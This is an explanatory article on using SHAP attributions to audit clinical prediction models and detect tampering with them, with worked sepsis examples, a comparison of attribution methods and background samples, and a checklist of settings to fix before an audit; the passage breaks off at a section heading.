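# Using SHAP to audit and secure clinical machine learning

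## What Shapley values say about a clinical prediction

A clinical prediction model takes a patient's hospital records and returns a number, usually the probability of an outcome such as death or infection. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for dividing that number among the model's inputs. Each input gets a signed share, called its attribution, which is positive if the input raised this patient's prediction above the average and negative if it lowered it. Developers and auditors compute attributions to find out what a model relies on. Researchers have also used them to look for tampering with patient data, training data or models.

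The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns by cooperating. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as a central concept in the theory of cooperative games, with applications in economics and politics. At least three methods had already applied it to predictive models before Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named it SHAP. They showed that six existing explanation methods share one form, a constant plus one term for each input. These include LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only solution of this form with three properties they considered desirable, and they gave faster ways to approximate it.

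How common SHAP is in clinical papers depends on the field. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for adults with sepsis in intensive care and found an explainability method in 64, most often SHAP. Most of those studies used it to rank inputs over a whole cohort, and few connected the result to a treatment decision. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a scoping review, found explainability methods in only 22 studies, a third of its total, but 21 of the 22 used SHAP, with a marked rise in 2025. Other fields use it much less. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* counts 9 SHAP studies out of 121, and *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* counts 7 out of 169. In brain imaging, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based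 brain tumor analysis* found explainability methods in 40 of 213 studies. SHAP was among the most common, along with LIME and Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps over images. *Explainable AI in healthcare* reports a higher figure, about 21 of 36, but that review set out to collect uses of explainability, so its count doesn't show how common SHAP is in clinical papers in general.

### A sepsis score with three inputs

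Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a disordered response to infection. In this invented example, a hospital uses a model to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from blood lactate (which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen), age and heart rate. The model predicts a risk of 0.52 for one patient, while its average prediction over a set of comparison patients is 0.10. SHAP divides the difference, 0.42, among the three inputs.

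To do so it needs the model's prediction for every combination of known inputs.

| Inputs known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Lactate | 0.30 |
| Age | 0.15 |
| Heart rate | 0.14 |
| Lactate and age | 0.40 |
| Lactate and heart rate | 0.38 |
| Age and heart rate | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.52 |

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so "lactate known" needs an interpretation. A common one is to keep this patient's lactate, fill in age and heart rate from each patient in a comparison group (the background sample) in turn, and average the predictions. A different background sample can change every number in the table except the last.

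Shapley values divide the 0.42 among the inputs by adding the inputs one at a time, crediting each with the change it makes, and averaging its credit over all possible orders. The averaging is needed because the credit depends on the order, and there is no reason to prefer one order over another. If lactate comes first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.30, so its credit is 0.20. If it comes last, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.52, so its credit is 0.32.

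| Order of adding | Lactate | Age | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, age, heart rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Lactate, heart rate, age | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Age, lactate, heart rate | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Age, heart rate, lactate | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Heart rate, lactate, age | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Heart rate, age, lactate | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.255 | 0.090 | 0.075 |

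The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $i$ is the input with attribution $\phi_i$, and $S$ runs over every combination of the other inputs, including the empty one. The term $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known, so the bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, the change in the prediction when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The inputs before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those after it in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. With three inputs, this fraction is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two.

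For this patient:

- Lactate: (1/3)(0.20) + (1/6)(0.25) + (1/6)(0.24) + (1/3)(0.32) = 0.255
- Age: (1/3)(0.05) + (1/6)(0.10) + (1/6)(0.06) + (1/3)(0.14) = 0.090
- Heart rate: (1/3)(0.04) + (1/6)(0.08) + (1/6)(0.05) + (1/3)(0.12) = 0.075

Calculating Shapley values for three inputs takes only eight predictions. Each further input doubles that number, so a model with twenty inputs needs more than a million. SHAP software therefore mostly relies on shortcuts or approximations.

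Because of this averaging, a clinician cannot tell from a Shapley value how much of it is the input's separate effect and how much comes from interactions with other inputs. Alone, lactate adds 0.20 to the baseline, age 0.05 and heart rate 0.04, for a total of 0.29. The other 0.13 comes from interactions. Lactate and age together add 0.05 more than the sum of their separate effects, lactate and heart rate 0.04 more, age and heart rate 0.01 more, and all three together a further 0.03. The Shapley value splits each of these extra amounts equally among the inputs involved. Lactate therefore gets 0.20 + 0.025 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.255. Age gets 0.090, of which only 0.05 is its separate effect.

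### Four properties and their clinical meaning

The argument for averaging over orders is that no other rule has all four of the following properties.

Efficiency, called local accuracy in the SHAP literature, requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. For the sepsis patient, the average is 0.10 and the prediction is 0.52, and 0.10 + 0.255 + 0.090 + 0.075 = 0.52. This is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that the attributions were computed correctly, because any other three numbers that sum to 0.42 would also pass.

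Symmetry means that two inputs that contribute equally to every combination of the other inputs get the same attribution. If the model received heart rate twice, once from the bedside monitor and once from the nurse's chart, and used the two interchangeably, they would get equal shares. Each share would tend to be smaller than that of a single heart rate input, so duplicated measurements can make an important vital sign look minor.

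An input that never changes the prediction, whatever else is known, gets a Shapley value of zero. This is the null player property. If the model doesn't use the patient's bed number, the bed number should have no bar on the chart.

Additivity means that if a risk score adds the outputs of two models, each input's attribution for the score is the sum of its attributions for the two models. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so the forest's attribution for lactate is the average of the trees' attributions for lactate.

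Other sources list these properties differently. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives three axioms, with the null player property included in efficiency. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that it is enough to impose the properties on games built by adding and subtracting pieces of the game at hand, rather than on every conceivable game. Lundberg and Lee use local accuracy, a technical condition on missing inputs, and consistency. Consistency is useful when a hospital updates its software. If the new version responds to lactate at least as strongly as the old one in every combination of inputs, the attribution for lactate cannot fall.

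These results take the table of predictions, the function $v$, as given. They single out one way to divide the 0.42, but the analyst must still make assumptions about how to fill in the missing inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, conclude that no method is free of such assumptions. The analyst can draw the missing values from the background sample regardless of the known ones, or only from patients who resemble this one in the known inputs. The two approaches agree in general only when the inputs are statistically independent, and lactate and heart rate are not, since both tend to rise in very ill patients. Two analysts can therefore compute exact Shapley values for the same patient and model and get different attributions. Even the bed number may get a nonzero attribution under the second approach if certain beds hold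 sicker patients, because knowing the bed then changes the expected lactate.

### Reading the plots

Software usually draws a single patient's attributions as a waterfall plot. For the sepsis patient, the plot starts at the average prediction of 0.10. The bar for lactate raises the total to 0.355, the bar for age to 0.445 and the bar for heart rate to 0.52. The software normally sorts the bars by size, which is unrelated to the order in which the model processed the inputs.

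Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, work through a waterfall plot from a random forest trained on 1,189 heart disease records. For their Patient 22, the two largest bars nearly cancel: chest pain type contributes −0.15 and the slope of the ST segment on the electrocardiogram contributes +0.14. All the bars together sum to −0.1915, which the paper describes as a predicted risk about 36% lower than the average patient's. Both figures are correct, because the sum is a drop of about 19 percentage points from an average that must be near 0.53, and that drop is about 36% of the average. Each bar is also in percentage points, so a clinician who read −0.15 as a 15% relative reduction in risk would be mistaken.

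The units also need care because many tools plot attributions in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the outcome. On that scale, the sepsis patient's bars would sum to about 2.28, and no formula converts each bar on its own into the probabilities above.

A beeswarm plot shows many patients at once. Each input has a row, with one dot per patient. The dot's horizontal position is the attribution, and its colour shows whether that patient's value for the input was low or high. In the heart disease example, high values of ST slope sit far to the right and low values far to the left, so the model responds to that input strongly and in one direction. The dots for sex fall into two clusters. Higher age generally goes with higher predicted risk, but the dots spread widely, which suggests that the effect of age depends on other inputs. The attributions for fasting blood sugar are close to zero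 for nearly everyone.

Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that such a plot can mislead in two ways. It can hide a small group of patients for whom an input matters greatly. Its colours also leave out clinical context, so a cholesterol value at the high end of the scale may represent good control in a patient on statins. They trained and explained the forest on the same records and did not test how well it predicts, so their own plots serve only to teach the method.

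### Why an attribution is not a cause

Lactate's Shapley value of 0.255 describes how the model computed its prediction. It does not mean that lactate caused the illness, or that a drug that lowered lactate would reduce the patient's risk by 0.255. It also differs from how much the prediction would fall without the lactate result, which is 0.32, from 0.52 with all three inputs to 0.20 with only age and heart rate.

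Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that Shapley values can suggest a relationship between a feature and a disease where none exists, using an example simple enough to check by hand. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, and carbohydrate intake at breakfast is unrelated to whether they have it. The Shapley values nonetheless give high carbohydrate intake a negative attribution, as though a large breakfast protected against diabetes.

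Two patients with the same glucose reading of 140 show why eating more carbohydrate can lower the predicted probability of diabetes. One ate 60 units of carbohydrate at breakfast, the average amount. This patient's expected reading is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, so the probability of diabetes is about 94%. The other ate 110 units, which raises the expected readings to 129 and 169. The probability of diabetes falls below 1% because the larger breakfast accounts for the glucose. A good model should use carbohydrate this way, and carbohydrate's negative attribution accurately describes what such a model does, but it is a mistake to read the attribution as physiology. Two unrelated causes of the same measurement become associated once the measurement is known, which statisticians call collider bias.

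Martin and Haufe propose computing the contributions from a causal diagram, which removes the attribution for carbohydrate in the breakfast example. Someone has to supply the diagram, because data alone generally cannot reveal it. That is easy for breakfast and glucose, but for a sepsis model with dozens of laboratory values it would be a research project of its own. The resulting attributions would also answer a different question from the one an auditor of the model is asking.

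Treatment produces a similar confusion. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a risk model that learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk of complications. The records were accurate, but those patients had done well because they typically received aggressive care. Asthma would have a negative attribution in that model, and a hospital that responded by treating asthma patients less urgently would withdraw the care that had kept them safe. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) describes a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care, where SHAP ranked sedative use among the most influential inputs. Sedation may well reflect how ill patients are and how many tubes and lines they have. Zhang and colleagues warn that an important feature may reflect an association, a confounder or a fault in the data, and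 that causal questions need separate methods.

### Auditing, tampering and motives

Attributions help an auditor because they describe the model. Padmanabhan and colleagues also cite a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific marks in chest X-rays. Such a mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. An attribution that exposes the mark is useful because it shows that the model relied on it by mistake. An auditor in this sense assumes the patient data are genuine and checks whether the model uses them acceptably.

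SHAP's other use is to detect tampering, the deliberate alteration of patient data, training data or the model itself. The auditor compares new attributions with a record of normal ones. Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, reasoned that an attack which changes part of an input should also change how much weight the model places on that part. For health records and chest X-rays, they built detectors, which are second models that use the attributions to flag suspicious inputs. Once the model and the background sample are fixed, exact attributions depend only on the patient's inputs, so they can make traces of tampering easier to find but cannot add evidence that the inputs lack. If someone replaces the sepsis patient's lactate with a believable normal value, the attributions will look like those of a patient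 whose lactate really is normal.

Tampering can happen in four places.

The most direct attack is to change the patient's input, such as a laboratory value, a diagnosis code or the pixels of a scan, before it reaches the model. An input altered slightly to make the model give a wrong output is called an adversarial example. The most obvious motive is money. Watson and Al Moubayed note that fraud is already pervasive in American healthcare, and if an insurer pays according to the severity a model assigns, a clinic gains by making its patients look sicker. They see a similar incentive in drug and device approval, where trials increasingly use software to measure a patient's response. They cite an estimate that the median cancer drug brings in $1.67 billion, so a sponsor might want the scans to show improvement.

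In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or relabels training records so that the finished model gives wrong outputs, perhaps only for certain patients. A company that contributes data to a shared research collection could have a commercial reason to do this, such as making a model recommend the company's test more often. One poisoned data set can affect every hospital that uses a model trained on it.

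The model file holds the trained parameters, and someone with access to the server can edit or replace it. An extortionist might do this to demand a ransom from a hospital. A supplier might quietly install a cheaper or newer version than the one that passed validation, to avoid the cost of validating again.

The data feed carries laboratory results and vital signs from the hospital's systems to the model. Altering it affects all patients at once, while their charts may still look correct. A hospital whose funding depends on its sepsis figures has a reason to keep high lactate results from reaching an alarm that counts cases. Feeds also fail without tampering. If a laboratory switches from reporting lactate in millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, every value becomes about nine times larger, and the attributions for lactate may shift as abruptly as they would under an attack. Drift,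 a gradual or sudden change in the patients or measurements without tampering, can have the same effect. An unusual pattern of attributions is therefore a reason to check the feed, but determining whether someone altered it deliberately requires other evidence, such as access logs and the laboratory's records.

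## Choosing the SHAP method and the comparison patients

An auditor can read a sudden shift in SHAP attributions as a sign of a changed data feed only if nothing else would have caused it. Attributions also shift when an analyst changes the settings used to calculate them. These settings include what replaces an absent input, which algorithm to use, which patients make up the background sample, and whether to explain a probability or its log-odds.

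### What stands in for an absent input

Filling in absent inputs regardless of the known ones is the interventional treatment, and filling them in from patients who share the known ones is the conditional treatment. In symbols, the two entries for a combination $S$ in the table of predictions are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,Z_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

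where $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds this patient's known values, $Z_{\bar S}$ holds a background patient's values for everything else, and $X$ is a random patient from the population.

A simple model shows the difference. It takes two laboratory values, doubles the first and ignores the second, so $f = 2x_1$. Both values are standardised (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8. For a patient with a value of 1 on both, the prediction is 2, while the average prediction is 0.

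| Values known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Only one row differs, because a patient with a 1 on the second test has an expected value of 0.8 on the first, which makes the conditional prediction 1.6. Averaged over the two orders, the interventional attributions are (2 + 2)/2 = 2 for the first value and 0 for the second. The conditional ones are (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2 and (1.6 + 0)/2 = 0.8, so the second value gets 40% of the credit although the model never uses it. For this patient, the second value's attribution equals the correlation between the tests, so two perfectly correlated tests would get equal credit. If the second value were −1 instead, its attribution would be −0.8 and the first value's would be 2.8, which is more than the whole prediction.

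The argument for interventional SHAP is that it reflects only how the model uses its inputs, so an input the model ignores gets an attribution of zero. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended interventional SHAP for almost all uses, arguing that conditional attributions confuse association with causation.

The weakness of the interventional treatment is that it runs the model on combinations of values that almost no real patient has. In the two-test example, about 16% of background patients have a second value below −1, and the interventional treatment pairs all of those values with this patient's first value of 1. Among real patients with a 1 on the first test, only about 0.1% have a second value that low. This does no harm when the model ignores the second test. But a random forest that uses both tests has almost no training data for such combinations, and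 its arbitrary predictions for them go into the average. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland favoured conditional attributions in risk management for this reason.

The conditional approach avoids impossible patients, but the analyst must estimate how the absent values are distributed given the known ones, for every choice of which values are known. With twenty laboratory values, there are more than a million such distributions, many based on few or no matching patients.

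An auditor needs interventional attributions to find out whether the model uses an input, or what would happen to the prediction if a faulty feed replaced that input. Conditional attributions are suited to finding out what an input's value indicates about the prediction. For example, suppose a model receives a patient's postcode but not their ethnicity, and an auditor adds ethnicity as an input that the model ignores. The interventional attribution for ethnicity is zero by construction, but the conditional attribution will generally not be zero if ethnicity helps to predict postcode and postcode changes the predicted risk. A nonzero conditional attribution is a reason to look for indirect discrimination, but it would be wrong to report it as evidence that the model uses ethnicity as an input.

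Sarpong and Commey note that Sundararajan and Najmi counted at least four different quantities that researchers have published as Shapley values for a model, and found that they disagree even on simple examples. So when a supplier provides "SHAP values" with its model, the term alone doesn't identify what the supplier computed.

### KernelSHAP

Three algorithms cover most clinical models.

| Algorithm | Models it fits | Exact or sampled |
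|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Any model that returns predictions | Exact if it uses every combination of inputs, otherwise sampled |
| TreeSHAP | Decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees | Exact |
| GradientSHAP | Neural networks and other models with gradients | Sampled |

"Exact" means exact for a given background sample. If the analyst draws another hundred comparison patients, interventional attributions from TreeSHAP change too.

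KernelSHAP needs only the model's predictions, so an auditor can use it on a supplier's model without seeing inside. It takes a set of combinations of known inputs, fills in the absent values from the background sample, and averages the predictions for each combination. It then fits a linear model to those averages, with one coefficient per input. The coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee proved that they equal the Shapley values if the fit covers all combinations and gives a combination with $s$ of the $M$ inputs known the weight

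$$\pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

The weight is infinite when no inputs or all inputs are known, so the software forces the fit to exactly match the average prediction in the first case and the patient's own prediction in the second.

For the sepsis patient, the other six combinations each have a weight of 1/3, and the coefficients must add up to 0.42. Lactate raises the prediction by 0.20 when it comes first and by 0.32 when it comes last, with a mean of 0.26. The corresponding means are 0.095 for age and 0.08 for heart rate. The three means add up to 0.435, which is 0.015 too high, so least squares subtracts 0.005 from each. The results are 0.255, 0.090 and 0.075, the same as the Shapley values in the table of orders.

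With more inputs, the analyst can evaluate only some of the combinations. If the sepsis run had skipped the combination of age and heart rate, the fit would have given 0.223 for lactate, 0.106 for age and 0.091 for heart rate. These values would still pass the local accuracy check, because the fit forces them to add up to 0.42. The weights help the analyst choose which combinations to evaluate. With twenty inputs, a combination with one known input has a weight of 0.05, while a combination with ten has a weight of about one millionth. When only some combinations can be evaluated, the most useful are therefore those with almost none or almost all of the inputs known.

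### TreeSHAP

A decision tree sends a patient through a series of splits, such as "lactate above 2?", to a leaf that holds a prediction. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion et al., 2019) uses this structure to compute Shapley values without sampling. The algorithm follows the patient's branch when the input used in a split is known. When that input is absent, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training patients who went that way.

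Repeating this for every combination would be as slow as before. TreeSHAP instead passes through the tree once, tracking what share of the combinations of each size would reach each branch. At the leaves, it applies the Shapley weights for those sizes. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, whereas the running time of full enumeration doubles with each added input. Lundberg and colleagues checked the results against full enumeration on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 inputs. For a kidney disease model with 333 inputs, they estimated that sampling would take almost two days of processor time to reduce the noise to 1% of the tenth-largest attribution.

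This original version is path-dependent. An interventional version compares the patient with one background patient at a time, follows the branches that a mix of their values could take, and averages the results over the background sample. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) supplied the formal proof that the interventional version had lacked. The proof also covers categories that a model receives as several yes/no columns, such as type of chest pain.

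The two versions can disagree sharply. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), the path-dependent version is meant to estimate conditional Shapley values but does so imperfectly, while interventional attributions depend only on the model's predictions. For example, an invented alarm goes off (a prediction of 1) when lactate and heart rate are both high. Of 100 training patients, 40 have high lactate, 40 have a high heart rate and 30 have both. A tree can check either lactate or heart rate first and make the same predictions. For a patient with both high, the attributions are as follows.

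| Version | Lactate | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree checks lactate first | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| Path-dependent, tree checks heart rate first | 0.175 | 0.525 |
| Interventional or exact conditional, either tree | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In the tree that checks lactate first, when only heart rate is known, the algorithm uses the overall rate of high lactate, 40%, although the rate among patients with a high heart rate is 75%. This error occurs because the two inputs are correlated; if they were independent, both trees would give equal shares. An auditor who uses path-dependent attributions to compare two versions of a model could therefore see the top two inputs swap ranks even though no prediction had changed.

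The software's default has also changed. Lundberg and colleagues described the path-dependent version as the default in 2019, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* gives the interventional version as the default in 2023. If a methods section only says "TreeSHAP with default settings", readers can't tell which version the researchers used.

### GradientSHAP

A chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, far too many for either approach above. For a neural network, though, one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel at once, meaning how fast the prediction changes as that pixel changes slightly. GradientSHAP draws a random comparison image, blends it with the patient's image in a random proportion, and computes the gradients at the blend. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference between the patient's pixel and the comparison pixel, and averages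 the results over many draws:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the patient's image, $x'$ is the comparison image, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method also applies to a neural network that takes laboratory values as input.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced this average as "expected gradients" in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. They wanted to avoid a weakness of Integrated Gradients, an older method that uses a single comparison image, often an entirely black one. When the comparison image is black, black pixels in the patient's image can never get any credit because they don't differ from it. That would be a serious fault on a chest X-ray, where air outside a collapsed lung shows up dark. In tests on synthetic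 data, expected gradients scored higher than Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks, usually by a few percent or less.

GradientSHAP uses random samples, so its attributions add up to the right total only approximately. More draws reduce this error, but the attributions don't always approach the Shapley value. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) identifies the quantity they approach as the Aumann–Shapley value, a cost-sharing rule from economics. Suppose a model multiplies one input by the square of another, $f = x_1x_2^2$, and the patient has a 1 on both inputs while the single comparison patient has a 0 on both. The prediction rises from 0 to 1 only when both inputs take the patient's values, so the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Averaging the gradients along the line from the comparison patient to the patient gives 1/3 to the first input and 2/3 to the second. *Scaling Vision Models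 Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) lists GradientSHAP's assumptions as including independent inputs and roughly linear model behaviour between comparison and patient. It also describes a version that adds random noise to the image, which is another setting to record.

### Which patients to compare with

A SHAP attribution is always relative to a set of comparison patients, called the background. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee give an input's interventional attribution as its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the background average. If a model adds 0.05 to the risk for each millimole per litre of lactate, and the patient's lactate is 4, then lactate's attribution is 0.05 times the difference between 4 and the background average.

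| Background sample | Average lactate | Attribution for lactate |
|---|---|---|
| General ward patients | 1.5 | +0.125 |
| Intensive care patients | 3.0 | +0.05 |
| Patients in septic shock | 5.0 | −0.05 |

All three are correct. Lactate makes this patient look worse than other patients on the ward but better than patients in shock. A nurse who asks why the alarm went off on the ward needs the first row.

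A background sample can also be a single record. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper about bank forecasts, points out that GradientSHAP explains the difference between the current run and an earlier one if the earlier run is its only comparison, while a broader sample explains the difference from an average forecast. Likewise, if a hospital patient's predicted risk jumped overnight, yesterday's record is the right comparison, and the attributions then divide the overnight change among the model's inputs.

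For most audits, the background should be a random sample of patients from the hospital and period under audit. The supplier's training patients can differ from these patients in age, severity of illness or the laboratory equipment used to test them, and part of each attribution would then reflect that difference. To look for tampering or a broken data feed, the auditor needs to keep using the same sample from a period with verified data. If the software refreshed the background every month, the background would gradually include the altered data, making the change harder to detect.

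*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that attributions should be computed against each background patient separately and then averaged. Lundberg and Lee's DeepSHAP, a method for neural networks, originally used a single artificial patient with the average value of every feature, which is faster. That patient may have a value of 0.48 for male sex and 0.3 for a diabetes diagnosis, where a real patient would have 0 or 1, and the model's prediction for such a record generally differs from its average prediction for real patients.

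### Probability or log-odds

Many gradient-boosted classifiers add up their trees' outputs in log-odds, then convert the total to a probability. TreeSHAP relies on that addition, so log-odds are its natural scale for these models. Log-odds attributions don't convert exactly to probability attributions, so Lundberg and colleagues' interventional version of TreeSHAP approximates them by working through the background patients one at a time. If a random forest averages its trees' probabilities, TreeSHAP can attribute the predicted probability directly.

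The choice between probability and log-odds also affects what an auditor finds. In the sepsis table, interactions account for 0.13 of the total of 0.42 (31%). If that table came from a single comparison patient, the auditor can convert each entry to log-odds, and interactions then account for only 0.08 of 2.28 (4%). Almost all of the apparent interaction came from the probability scale, because the same change in log-odds changes the probability more at medium risk than at low risk. Lactate's share of the total is 61% on both scales.

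Log-odds are better for checking how a model combines its inputs. But they can exaggerate differences that no clinician would act on, since a rise in probability from 0.90 to 0.988 counts as much as one from 0.10 to 0.50. If the hospital triggers an alarm at a fixed probability, the auditor should explain the probability instead.

### Repeating the calculation for an unchanged patient

A SHAP method is repeatable if running it again on the same record gives the same attributions. This is separate from how the attributions respond when the record changes. TreeSHAP is exactly repeatable when the model and background data are fixed, but attributions from methods that use sampling vary between runs.

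The simplest sampling method draws random orders of the inputs and averages each input's marginal contribution over them. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many. Suppose the contributions of two inputs have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the true attributions are 0.050 and 0.045. With $m$ independent orders for each input, the standard error of the difference is $0.10\sqrt{2/m}$. For the gap of 0.005 to equal two standard errors,

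$$2\times 0.10\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}=0.005\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=3{,}200$$

With 3,200 orders for each input, the run ranks the two inputs correctly about 98% of the time, compared with about 64% with 100 orders. A clinician who sees the two bars on a plot cannot tell how many orders the run used.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to a transformer (a type of neural network), on four data sets. One was clinical, with eight measurements for predicting diabetes in 392 women, and the others concerned credit and income. They ran KernelSHAP five times on each test record, drawing a new random background of 100 records each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They saw similar patterns with a second sampling method.

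In nearly every comparison, the overall distance between two sets of attributions stayed under the threshold Hwang and colleagues had set from simulated random variation. But the rankings were much less stable. For the transformer, the top three inputs changed in 30% of comparisons on the diabetes data and in 49% on the largest credit-scoring set. The single most important input differed between at least two of the five runs for 11% of the diabetes patients and 68% of the credit records. On the credit-scoring data, the rankings for confident predictions sometimes varied more than those for uncertain ones.

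The diabetes figures come from only 79 test patients, but a second clinical data set gave worse results. That data set had 278 inputs for classifying heart rhythm disorders, and KernelSHAP was limited to 1,024 combinations of them. For the two neural networks tested, the top-ranked input changed between runs for 52% to 55% of the 84 test patients, and the top three changed in roughly four out of five comparisons. An auditor can't rely on a ranking from one run for a model with that many inputs.

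Larger backgrounds made the top three more stable. On the credit-scoring data, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 records cut changes in the top three from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training patients almost eliminated these changes, because there was no longer a sample to redraw and the software could try all 256 combinations of the eight inputs. Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues in which stability also improved as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 records. However, larger backgrounds take longer to run. One credit-scoring run over 9,000 records took about a day on a single graphics processor with 100 background records, so 1,600 would take about 16 days if the time grows in proportion.

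KernelSHAP can also produce repeatable results with less computation by using K-means to replace the background with a small number of cluster centres. Runs then agreed closely with each other but often disagreed with attributions from the full training set. For the decision tree on the credit-scoring data, the difference in the top three exceeded the random-variation threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for an ordinary random background. The cluster centres are a different comparison group, so the attributions, though stable, explain how the prediction differs from a different baseline.

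Hwang and colleagues also tried conditional attributions on the diabetes data. The leading input varied for 10% and 13% of patients in the two neural networks, compared with 14% and 17% with interventional attributions. The two methods had different sampling budgets, so their treatment of absent inputs may not explain the difference.

They ran KernelSHAP on tree models too, so that every model went through the same procedure. An auditor with access to the trees can avoid KernelSHAP's sampling noise by using TreeSHAP.

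Retraining the model can also change the attributions, because training involves random choices such as the starting values of a neural network. Hwang and colleagues retrained the models with different seeds, the numbers that fix these choices, while keeping the explanation settings the same. Retraining generally changed the attributions more than redrawing the background did on the two small data sets, including diabetes, but less on the two large ones. The result on small data sets matters to anyone who reads a published ranking as a finding about a disease, because clinical models are often trained on a few hundred patients.

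SHAP values vary between retrained models because the models use the inputs differently, so more sampling cannot remove that variation. It doesn't matter for an audit of the model file that runs in a hospital, which concerns that file alone. But if the supplier says that its method "relies on glucose", or plans to retrain every quarter, the auditor should ask for several refits and report the range of SHAP values across them.

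### Settings to fix before the audit starts

An analyst who tries several backgrounds and scales and then chooses among the results can make a problematic input seem to have little influence. The auditor should therefore decide the following and write the decisions down before computing attributions for any patient in the audit, and keep the list with the audit record.

1. The question, and with it the treatment of absent inputs. For most audits of what a model relies on, this means interventional attributions.
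2. The exact model file, and whether the audit explains its probability or its log-odds.
3. What counts as one input. If the model splits chest pain type into four yes/no columns, the auditor should explain the original category. Otherwise the software will invent patients with two types at once.
4. The background sample: which hospital, which dates, which patients and how many. The auditor should save the records themselves, since a description isn't enough to rebuild the sample.
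5. The algorithm, the software version and every setting that affects the result, including those left at their defaults.
6. The number of combinations, orders or draws, the number of repeat runs and their seeds. A pilot on patients outside the audit can show how many it takes for the leading inputs to stay the same.
7. The smallest difference that counts. If repeat runs move an attribution by 0.01, the auditor should report inputs at 0.050 and 0.045 as tied.
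8. The number of refitted models, if the audit covers the training method as well as the model file.

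## Measuring how attributions change when the input changes

If the model, background sample and software settings are fixed, any change in a patient's attributions beyond sampling error comes from a change in the patient's record. Records often change for reasons that have little to do with the patient. A second lactate test on the same blood gives a slightly different number, a nurse rounds a heart rate, or a scanner compresses an image. Attributions are stable if such changes barely affect them. An auditor needs to know how stable they are before comparing them between two patients, or for one patient on two days, and before treating a shift as a sign of tampering.

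### A jump at a lactate threshold

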